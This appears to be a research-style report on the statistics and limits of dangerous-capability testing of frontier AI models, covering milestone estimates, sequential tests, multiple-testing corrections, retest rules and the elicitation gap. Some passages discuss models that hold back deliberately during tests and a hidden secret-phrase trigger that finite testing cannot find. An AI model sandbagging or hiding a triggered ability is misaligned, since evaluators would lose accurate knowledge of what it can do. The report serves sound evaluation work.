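It is unclear how well any of these methods would work on an agent that takes hundreds of actions. Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns, but they tested only single questions, and their method requires access to the model's weights. The formula multiplies together a weighting factor for each turn, so small mismatches between the original and altered models could build up over a long task.

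### Splitting a long task into milestones

For agents, testers can instead divide a task into milestones, start the model at each one, and multiply the success rates. If an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of four milestones, it will complete the whole task about once in 10,000 runs. A hundred runs from each milestone, 400 in all, would produce about ten successes per milestone, enough for a rough estimate even if no run completed the whole task.

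Phuong and colleagues used this method in 2024 on early Gemini models. The models failed at every step, which put an upper limit of 1 in 2,700 on their chance of completing the task.

Later that year, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the milestone method underestimates the true success rate on many real tasks because its assumptions are too restrictive. An agent may not follow the route the testers laid out. If the agent in the example also has a 1% chance of finding a shortcut past all four milestones, it finishes about once in 100 runs, a hundred times as often as estimated.

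Phuong and colleagues had also tried letting an expert choose among actions that the model proposed, then adjusting the estimate to account for the expert's help. Højmark and colleagues found that this "expert best-of-N" method underestimated success on every task, and by more than the milestone method did. They attributed the underestimates to the adjustment.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also calculate how many failed attempts testers need to observe to put a chosen upper limit on the chance that an agent that keeps trying will succeed. Suppose testers want 97.5% confidence that an agent facing four milestones has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing within a million attempts, each at a single milestone. They need about 1,200 failed test attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but about 16 million if it keeps its progress. If only some milestones save progress,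 testers should usually focus on the longest stretches the agent must complete without failing.

### What a finite set of tests can certify

All these methods assume something about cases that nobody tested, such as that a trend continues in a straight line or that there is only one route through a task. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves when black-box tests, in which an evaluator sees only the model's responses, need such assumptions and when they don't.

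Testers can certify average performance by random sampling, whatever the model is like inside. To estimate it in *m* different settings, such as different groups of users, they need a number of samples on the order of

(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ) / ε²

where ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, and *V* measures how badly a single pool of test questions covers all the settings. If the settings overlap a lot, *V* is small and adding more of them costs little. If they have nothing in common, the number of samples can grow in proportion to *m*.

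Certifying that a model has no exceptions, or almost none, is much harder. The proof considers programs that output "yes" or "no" for each of the 2ᵏ possible strings of *k* bits. One program always outputs "no". Another outputs "yes" only on a block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. An evaluator who makes *T* queries has at most a *T*(2*M* + 1)/2ᵏ chance of hitting the block. If that bound is no more than a quarter, every answer is "no" at least three-quarters of the time, and the evaluator can't tell the two programs apart. Any estimate of the number of exceptions must then be wrong by more than *M* for at least one of them. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer before the first hit is "no".

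With 40-bit inputs, for example, there are about 1.1 trillion possibilities. If 20,001 of them are exceptions, 13 million random queries have less than a 24% chance of finding one. This is consistent with the rule of three. Thirteen million failures on random inputs show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one input in 4 million is an exception, but they cannot show that there are none.

The theorem is about counting a model's errors, but "yes" could equally mark the prompts on which a model succeeds at a dangerous task. Claiming that the model can't do the task then means claiming that no prompt produces a "yes", and the impossibility result applies to that claim. The positive result about averages supports a weaker claim, that the model rarely succeeds on prompts drawn from a stated distribution. That may be enough to predict accidental harm from ordinary users, but it is less useful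 against attackers, who search for the prompts that work.

An attacker who can only send queries also has trouble finding a well-hidden exception. But attackers together may send far more queries than the testers did, and anyone who planted the exception knows where it is. A model that shows an ability only when given a secret phrase would fit the theorem closely.

Wu and colleagues prove the impossibility result for Boolean circuits, networks of simple logical operations. They expect a similar result for neural networks but do not prove one. They give parity functions as an exception. A parity function computes whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random tests would almost certainly distinguish them.

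Most real skills probably fall between a parity function and a single hidden block. A model that can exploit one software flaw can usually exploit others like it, so failures on a varied set of flaws are evidence that it would fail on untested ones too. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the skill transfers between tasks, which testers could measure on models that already have it.

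## When may testing stop, and when must it be repeated?

Testers do not have to fix the number of attempts in advance. If a model succeeds on its first three attempts at a dangerous task, another 250 will rarely change the verdict, so deciding when to stop based on the results can save a lot of work. But this flexibility also lets a developer stop when the results happen to look safe, or start again after an unwelcome result, and both make misses more likely.

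### A rule for stopping early

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, in which testers weigh the evidence after every attempt. They first choose two success rates to tell apart. Suppose they call a model dangerous if it succeeds on 5% of attempts and acceptable if it succeeds on 1%, and they will tolerate at most 1% misses and 5% false alarms. (A 1% rate is only acceptable if an attacker gets few tries.)

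They keep a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. They stop when it crosses one of two limits:

flag when the ratio reaches (1 − miss rate) / false alarm rate = 0.99/0.05 = 19.8

clear when the ratio falls to miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate) = 0.01/0.95 ≈ 0.0105

The test clears a model that fails its first 111 attempts. Each success adds about 39 to the number of failures needed, so a model with one success needs 150 failures to be cleared. The test flags a model that succeeds twice in its first seven attempts or three times in its first 47.

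A simpler rule is to make 90 attempts and pass the model only if it never succeeds. This meets the target for misses, because a model with a 5% success rate would pass just under 1% of the time (0.95⁹⁰). But a model with an acceptable success rate of 1% has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once and being flagged. To meet both targets with a fixed number of attempts, testers need 259 attempts and must allow up to five successes.

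| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Average attempts if *p* = 1% | Average attempts if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 attempts, no success allowed | 1% | 60% | 90 | 90 |
| 259 attempts, up to five successes allowed | 1% | 5% | 259 | 259 |
| Wald's test | 1% | about 3% | about 175 | about 85 |

Wald's test saves about a third of the attempts on acceptable models and two-thirds on dangerous ones. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report a similar saving in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (ICML 2026). Their sequential procedure gives the same guarantees as a fixed test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the model lacks the capability.

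Stopping early saves fewer attempts when a model's success rate falls between the two rates. Testing a model that succeeds on 2.5% of attempts takes about 250 attempts on average, and the test flags it slightly more than half the time. Some runs last much longer, so testers need a maximum number of attempts and a rule for models that reach it. Flagging those models keeps the miss rate within its target.

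Sequential testing cannot reduce the number of attempts needed to clear a model if one genuine success is enough to flag it. A model without the ability fails every attempt, and testers need 90 straight failures to keep the chance of missing a model with a 5% success rate below 1%. Sequential testing still saves time on dangerous models because testers can stop at the first success, which takes 20 attempts on average at that rate.

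Running agents in parallel can also bias results that are checked before every attempt has finished. An agent that gives up quickly fails long before a successful agent finishes a long attack, so the first results contain too many failures. Testers can avoid this by counting attempts in the order they started.

### Looking at any moment

Wald's test remains valid when testers check the results after every attempt, but the usual 95% upper limit does not. Suppose testers recalculate that limit after each attempt and clear the model as soon as the limit drops below 5%. A model that succeeds on exactly 5% of attempts has a 5% chance of passing at the first opportunity, after 59 straight failures. If it succeeds once or twice, testing continues and it can still pass later. Its chance of having passed reaches about 11% by attempt 153, and it is certain to pass eventually if testing continues indefinitely.

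"Anytime-valid" tests remove this problem. Many of them use an e-process, which *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) defines as a running score that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, no matter when testers stop. The score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair casino, where someone who starts with $1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, however they decide when to leave.

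To limit misses, testers take "the model is dangerous" as the hypothesis. In the example, they multiply the score by 0.99/0.95 after each failure and divide it by 5 after each success, and they clear the model only if the score reaches 100. A model that succeeds on 5% or more of its attempts has at most a 1% chance of ever passing. A model passes if it fails its first 112 attempts, one more than Wald's test requires.

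Requiring the extra failure lets testers stop when the budget runs out, read the transcripts, and add 50 attempts the next week, as long as every attempt stays in the score. Cutting the chance of a miss from 1% to 0.1% also takes fairly few more attempts, raising the required run of failures from 112 to 168.

With this way of scoring, a model will eventually pass if its success rate is below about 2.5%, but a model at 4% may never pass. Ramdas shows how to mix many ways of scoring into one test that is certain to reject a false hypothesis eventually, and proves the exact conditions under which such a test exists. These results assume independent attempts, so rewordings of one task provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts would.

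### Which error does a correction prevent?

Testers often examine several capabilities, or several measures of one capability, so errors accumulate within a single evaluation as they do across releases. Statisticians usually use a multiple-testing correction. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests.

The correction limits only the chance of rejecting the starting hypothesis when it is true. If the starting hypothesis is that the model is harmless, a correction makes it harder to flag the model, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. If the starting hypothesis is that the model is dangerous, a correction reduces misses by making it harder to clear the model.

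OpenAI used the first kind of starting hypothesis in a trial of GPT-4. In the trial, described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students worked on five tasks covering the stages of making a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. None of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, but according to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that.

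Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. Correcting for this by dividing the 5% significance level by 50 leaves 0.1% for each comparison. If a comparison would miss a certain effect 20% of the time at the 5% level, it would miss that effect about 73% of the time at the 0.1% level.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, identified the correction as the main objection to the trial. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, argued that the correction suits a search through many unrelated tests with no clear prediction, whereas this trial had an obvious main question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had understated the risk, probably by accident.

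Marcus is right that a screen for danger should not weaken its main test by correcting for dozens of minor ones. But choosing total accuracy as the main measure after seeing the results would invite the selective reporting that such corrections exist to prevent. OpenAI could have avoided both problems by naming one main measure before the trial. A significant result would still have shown only that GPT-4 helped, not that it helped enough to be dangerous. OpenAI conceded that nobody yet knew how much help was too much, and that a trial with 100 participants could detect only very large effects. It also conceded that standard methods guard against false positives when false negatives may do far more harm.

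Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead ask when testers can conclude that a model's success rate is below a safety threshold, so the ordinary significance level limits how often testers wrongly declare a capability absent. They also provide corrections for testing several capabilities at once. Applying their methods to published data, they found that several widely cited negative results were based on too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

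With this starting hypothesis, correcting for multiple tests adds relatively few trials. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 straight failures. With a Bonferroni correction, it takes 459 for each capability when five are tested, and 757 when a hundred are. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also use a method named after R. J. Simes, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets a less strict standard for each successive result. The basic Simes test can only reject the claim that a model is dangerous in every area, so clearing areas one by one requires an extended version.

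Whether a screen needs a correction depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose a model is dangerous in five areas and each test has a 5% miss rate. If one flag stops the whole release, the model is released only if every test misses, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the developer instead adds safeguards separately for each area, the chance of leaving at least one area unprotected is 23% if misses are independent, and can be as high as 25% if they are not. A developer that decides area by area needs the correction more.

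### Rerunning until a pass

If an evaluation misses 10% of positive cases, and a developer runs it five times and counts only the best result, a dangerous model passes with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

This assumes that the runs are independent. If every run has the same blind spot, the miss rate stays at 10%.

When a test flags a model, developers have a reason to look for faults in the test. They might find that the model had seen the answers or that a grader was too generous, correct the problem and run the test again. If they don't look as hard for faults after a pass, such as a broken tool that made the model fail the task, these reruns push the results towards passing even when each correction is honest. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists this kind of motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing. It describes developers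 under a deadline who dismiss early warnings as false positives and then design new tests to justify the dismissal.

A developer can also choose the best of several results without repeating a test on the same model, for example by testing five nearly identical versions and releasing one that passes.

Repeating an evaluation is legitimate if the first result still counts. Suppose an evaluation flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by 9, and a pass on an independent second run divides them by 9, so the two results leave the odds unchanged. If 10% of models are dangerous, a model with one flag and one pass still has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Someone who saw only the pass would estimate 1.2%.

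An e-process includes this rule. A model that succeeds on two of its early attempts can still pass, but it needs 190 failures instead of 112. If testers discard those successes because the task was faulty, they should also discard the failures on that task. They should decide what counts as a fault before they know which results would be removed.

### How many dangerous models get through before one is caught?

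A developer that misses a dangerous ability in one model may catch it in the next. If the evaluation catches each dangerous release independently with probability *s*, the average number that slip through before the first catch is

(1 − *s*)/*s*

If misses are independent, a developer whose test has 90% sensitivity would release an average of about 0.11 dangerous models before catching one. That average rises to 1 at 50% sensitivity and 4 at 20%. Even a weak evaluation would therefore catch a dangerous model fairly soon, and the developer could then retest the models it had already released.

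Independence matters even more here than it did for the total number of misses. If a fixed gap in the tests hides the ability in every model of a series, every release gets through. With even a 2% chance of such a gap, the average number of missed releases grows without limit as the series continues, however well the evaluation works the other 98% of the time. In practice, the misses end when someone outside the evaluation notices the ability. If the chance of that is 25% after each release, a fixed gap lets through four dangerous models on average.

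Bova and colleagues model a case between these two, in which an evaluation gets better at catching a series as its models become more dangerous. They place all danger on a single scale and spread tests along it. A function *r*(*u*) gives the rate at which the tests detect danger around level *u*. A model at level *y* fails every test above *y*, so if the threshold is *y**, only the tests between *y** and *y* can reveal that the model has crossed it.

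The formula comes from dividing that interval into tiny pieces of width d*u*. The tests in each piece detect the danger with probability *r*(*u*) d*u*. Multiplying the chances that every piece detects nothing gives exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), so

P(crossing detected) = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y** to *y*

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. In the table, weak tests have a rate of 0.5 per unit of danger and strong tests a rate of 2. The last two columns assume that evaluators lack the resources to build good tests for the most dangerous models, so the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6.

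| True level of danger | Weak tests | Strong tests | Weak tests, few above 6 | Strong tests, few above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 86% | 39% | 86% |
| 7 | 63% | 98% | 45% | 88% |
| 10 | 92% | over 99.9% | 59% | 91% |

These rates match those Bova and colleagues report for their own examples. If danger rises by one unit per time step, strong tests along the whole scale detect the crossing after an average lag of 0.5 steps, and weak ones after 1.5 steps. If the weak tests become sparser above level 6, there is a 40% chance that they never detect the crossing. The average lag then falls to 1.27 steps because it excludes the missed crossings. An evaluator that reports only this average can therefore appear to detect danger faster when its tests have become worse.

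We can also count the lag in releases. If each new model is one unit more dangerous than the last, weak tests along the whole scale have a 39% chance of catching each one. By the earlier formula, about 1.5 dangerous models on average pass undetected before the first catch. If developers release two models for every unit of progress, about 3.5 do.

In this model, repeating an old test adds nothing, because its result stays the same until the AI system improves or evaluators build a new test. Evaluators therefore have to choose which level of danger to target with new tests. They can fall steadily behind if they concentrate on the current level and danger rises faster than they expect. But if they test only near a distant threshold, they may not see the danger approaching and may have no safeguards ready when it arrives. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests at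 the current level and tests near the threshold.

In a simulation where competition causes developers to cut spending on new tests, the tests they built earlier keep working for a while, so estimates of danger look accurate. Then, just past the threshold, the models become too capable for those tests to measure.

The statistical model places all dangers on one scale, but a real AI model may be excellent at hacking and poor at biology. It also assumes that tests at different levels fail independently and that no test gives a false positive. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that *r*(*u*) is hard to work out from published evaluations. We can therefore learn little about any real developer from the exact lags, but the general pattern seems right. Soon after an AI model crosses a threshold, few tests can show that it has, and a gap in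 the tests just above the threshold delays detection most.

### What triggers a retest

According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers can't run evaluations constantly in practice. So they need a rule for when to test again, and a safety margin large enough to cover any capabilities a model gains between tests.

Suppose a model's score rises by four points a month, and the danger level is 80. A developer that tests every three months should act at 68, and one that tests every six months should act at 56, before allowing for any error in the scores. If progress then doubles to eight points a month, the margin meant for six months lasts only three.

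Under its first safety framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in computing power and every three months of further training, according to the independent review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The current rule relies more on judgement. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google promises a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

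To decide whether to repeat testing, Google considers each new version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. It may also run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn when a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or move these thresholds.

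This reserves full assessments for the versions most likely to need them, but a dangerous version that the quick check misses won't be fully assessed. If the quick check catches 90% of the versions that have become dangerous, and the full assessment catches 90% of those, the overall sensitivity is 81%. A general benchmark could miss a model that has improved only at virology. Google's old compute rule could miss a model that had become much more capable through a small amount of well-chosen training.

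Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets deadlines for publishing risk analyses but does not specify which tests Anthropic must repeat for each report. The company commits to a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, it has 30 days from when it recognises that the model's risks from sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those it has analysed. These rules took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December.

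A released model can become more useful to attackers without further training if someone builds better tools for it or finds a better way to prompt it. Regular scheduled reviews give the developer a reason to look at the old model again in such cases, while rules based on training or new versions do not. Google monitors its models after release, but its explicit trigger for a new full assessment is a new version. New tools should also be a trigger, especially for models with open weights, which outsiders can keep improving after the developer stops working on them.

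OpenAI published its early warning about Astra within days of the test results, while the model was still in development. A model can be used internally or stolen before it is released, so waiting for the next release or report would have left a period without the right protections.

More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time, six independent tests will flag it at least once 47% of the time. Ramdas also covers a method for this problem, called change detection, which treats all attempts as one continuous stream and raises an alarm when the success rate seems to have risen. Testers choose a number γ (gamma), and the chance of a false alarm in the first *n* attempts is at most *n*/γ.

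If γ is 10,000, testers have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in 1,000 attempts. The best methods take about 220 attempts to detect a jump in the success rate from 1% to 5%, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 56 more. A developer could apply this to successive versions of a model by giving each one a few dozen fresh attempts at the same kinds of task. Several tests that are each too small to trigger an alarm could then trigger one together.

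## How far do tests fall short of what a model can do?

Testers can measure a model's success rate as precisely as they like by running enough trials, but only under their own conditions. A user with better prompts, better tools or a larger computing budget may succeed more often with the same model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test obtained and the performance a capable user could obtain. Running more trials does not shrink this gap, and it can make the test more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

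Suppose a developer will act if a model succeeds on at least 50% of a set of tasks. A capable user can get a 60% success rate, which is over the threshold, but the testers can get only 40%. With 100 independent tasks, the testers' score would reach 50% by luck about 3% of the time. With 1,000 tasks, that would happen about once in 10 billion tests.

| Number of tasks | Chance of a catch if testers get 40% | Chance of a catch if testers get 60% |
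|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 83% |
| 100 | 3% | 98% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10 billion | almost 100% |

If the testers get 40%, the ten-task test catches the model more often than the larger tests do only because its scores are noisier. With 1,000 tasks, the usual 95% interval runs from about 37% to 43%, so a reader who takes it at face value will conclude the model is clearly below the threshold.

Several small shortfalls can combine to produce a gap this large. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) multiplies the effects of nine choices, such as whether the model may use tools or reason at length. If each choice preserves 95% of the model's performance, 63% remains, and if each preserves 90%, 39% remains. Eight losses of 5% would be enough to reduce 60% to 40%. The calculation treats the losses as independent, but a strength in one area can partly make up for a weakness in another.

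Readers often cannot estimate these losses because papers leave out the test settings. Of the academic papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor checked in full, only 21% disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on.

### Early measurements of the gap

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared many kinds of improvement by their compute-equivalent gain. This is an estimate of how many times as much training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the improvement. Most of the techniques they reviewed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Any extra training usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

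One technique produced Toolformer, a fairly small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, though GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also warned that most gains apply only to certain kinds of task. Such narrow gains can still matter to testers, because a model needs only one dangerous skill to cross a threshold.

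The jump from 5% to 71% that Barnett and Thiergart cite for GPT-4 Turbo comes from a 2024 project called Naptime. Meta had published a benchmark in which models saw an entire program and had to provide an input that would exploit a flaw in it, without writing out any reasoning. Meta concluded that none of the models did very well. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, let the models reason, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's average scores, where 1.00 is perfect.

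| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime's tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the original prompt, 20 attempts raised the score far less than a single attempt with the right tools. All the extra points from repetition were partial credit, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50. Changing the prompt also helped the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 0.26 over 20 attempts with the tools and up to 0.72 after the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

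Even a perfect score did not mean that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, because every task contained a flaw that the model could reach directly. In real security research, much of the work is finding the right place to look.

### What larger budgets bring out

A more recent AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), measured in detail one cause of the gap, the amount of computing that a test allows. Most tests of agents stop the model after a certain number of steps, hours or tokens, which are the words or fragments of words that it reads and writes. The study raised these limits on seven benchmarks for up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

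The researchers tested six of the models on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with ten attempts at each task and nearly 24,000 attempts in all. Each attempt could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, which the researchers describe as one to three orders of magnitude above the benchmarks' defaults. When an attempt grew too long for the model's context window, the model summarised its earlier steps and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the attempts it was told how well each answer had scored, and in the other half only that the answer had been received.

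| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mostly newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six |
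| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |

For cybersecurity, the researchers reused AISI's earlier results from 71 short hacking exercises, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and from "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million. All ten models that took the exercises were still improving at the token limit, as were three of the five that attempted the network attack. Of the other two, the oldest had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score.

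The threshold for "still improving" is low, at a gain of only 0.3 points from the last doubling of the budget. The gains on mathematics and expert questions are averages, and individual models varied widely. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

The two small gains on software tasks, by contrast, could understate how much tests miss. McFadyen and colleagues measured them starting from the top of the range of published budgets, so the budget less than doubled. AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two benchmarks by about 25%. A developer that tests near the bottom of the usual range could therefore miss a lot of what a model can do.

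How failed attempts end can help testers tell whether a model lacked budget or ability. When models received feedback, 39% of their failed attempts on TerminalBench ran out of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro only about 1% did, and nearly all the others ended because the model kept giving the same answer. More tokens would do little for a model that repeats itself, but different tools or prompts might help.

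McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent design throughout, so they regard their results as a conservative lower bound on what extra computing can achieve. They also found that 42 of 61 published sources on the seven benchmarks did not document a token limit.

### One long attempt or many short ones?

Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between longer attempts and more attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues split the largest budget into ten shorter attempts, the share of expert questions that models answered correctly at least once rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the gain was only about 3 percentage points, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long attempt.

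Under the rule of three, more failed attempts give a lower upper limit on the success rate, but dividing a fixed number of tokens into many attempts can be a mistake on long tasks. Three billion tokens allow 300 attempts of 10 million tokens each. If all of them fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1%. But AISI found that no model could complete The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 10 million tokens per attempt, even the most capable model in AISI's tests would have failed all 300. A hundred attempts of 30 million tokens would use the same total and at least give the model a chance to succeed.

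In AISI's data, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter for a capability threshold. But the relationship is loose, and AISI has checked it only for cybersecurity and software engineering.

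### Why newer models can lose more

Newer models often make better use of a large token budget, so a fixed limit can hide more of their ability. On the hacking exercises, newer models tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between release date and gain (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but at most 0.20 on the other three benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues compared.

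AISI also measured how long a task could be, in human working time, before a model's success rate fell below 80%. For the best models, this "time horizon" was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had set its threshold at 8 hours, testing with the smaller budget would have missed a capability that the larger budget revealed.

The token budget also affects estimates of progress. Over a year of releases, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that compares each new model with the last one at a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate both the new model's capability and its improvement over the last. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks. The newest model in these comparisons dates from April 2026, and more capable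 ones have come out since.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the testing company Irregular, describes how a larger token budget could change a test's verdict. For example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. In their tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

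Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure falls at first because longer attempts begin to succeed, then rises because hopeless attempts run longer. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the best value, but a determined attacker who needs only one success may be willing to spend much more.

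### Retests in 2026

It is hard to tell from a retest whether the testing or the model improved. AISI's second test of Mythos Preview reversed its finding on Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial attack, but the test used a newer version of the model, so better elicitation may not have contributed to the change.

Experiments that change only the token budget avoid this problem. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on the two simulated attacks and found gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. This required no particular technical skill from the person running the model, so an attacker can close this part of the gap just by using more tokens.

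Closing other parts of the gap takes expertise. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that one security company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and help from human experts. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate the experts' contribution from the model's. Still, a serious attacker could easily put in four weeks of skilled work, which is more time than many outside testers get.

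### Whose best effort does the test represent?

Testers cannot try everything, so they need a reason to think they have tried enough. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that this reason depends on where the danger comes from.

If the danger is a human adversary, the developer can have a red team take the adversary's place, which Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation. This works if the red team has at least as much skill and labour as the people it represents. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, whom they probably outnumber and exceed in skill.

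The comparison also has to hold after the test. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test with better techniques as they are published. If the weights are public, the red team has to match everyone who will ever work on the model, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer can find a substitute for the whole research community.

The time testers have with a model matters as well as the number of testers. A hundred contractors who each have a model for three working days put in 300 days of work. One attacker working every weekday would match that in about 14 months.

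The other danger is that something in real use unlocks behaviour that never appeared in testing, even if nobody is trying to elicit it. Generalization-bounding elicitation is meant to limit this risk. For this, the developer needs a version of the model that performs at least as well on the dangerous task as the released model might.

One way to get such a version is to prompt a helpful-only model. The developer then has to list the reasons the model might still underperform. It may be reluctant to cause harm, imitate what a human would do when it could do better, or hold back deliberately. The developer must also argue that helpful-only training removed these habits. That is plausible for a general reluctance to cause harm, which would show up in training if the training included some dangerous tasks, but less plausible for a habit that appears only in the most important tests.

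Another way is to train the model on the dangerous task itself. This works only if whatever holds the model back in the test also appears during training, the training rewards better performance, and there are enough examples to change the model's behaviour.

Any of these conditions can fail even if the model isn't scheming. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them. Humans may also be unable to demonstrate the approach that suits the model best. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to copy the experts could have made them worse. A model might also learn over a month of work in a way that short training sessions cannot bring out.

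Barnett and Thiergart's exception for human misuse is essentially human-bounding elicitation. A well-staffed developer has a fair chance of meeting the conditions for this when the model is hosted. The conditions for generalization-bounding elicitation are much harder to check, and Redwood Research considers the effectiveness of that kind of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

### Days of access, shared limits and broken tools

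Outside testers often lack the time to match a serious attacker. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists access periods that developers and testers had disclosed. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025 took three weeks. In 2026, SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks.

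Apollo Research, another outside tester, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. That was better than publishing a weak negative result. miclchen's list of access periods may not be representative, since many developers don't disclose theirs, and miclchen compiled it partly with an AI model. But testers also said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

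Testers often share a single connection to the model, with capped usage. Running AISI's 71 hacking exercises five times each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, would take up to 17.75 billion tokens. Finishing in three days could require about 4 million tokens a minute around the clock. Many attempts would end early because the model succeeded or stopped trying, but a tight cap would still force testers to run fewer or shorter attempts.

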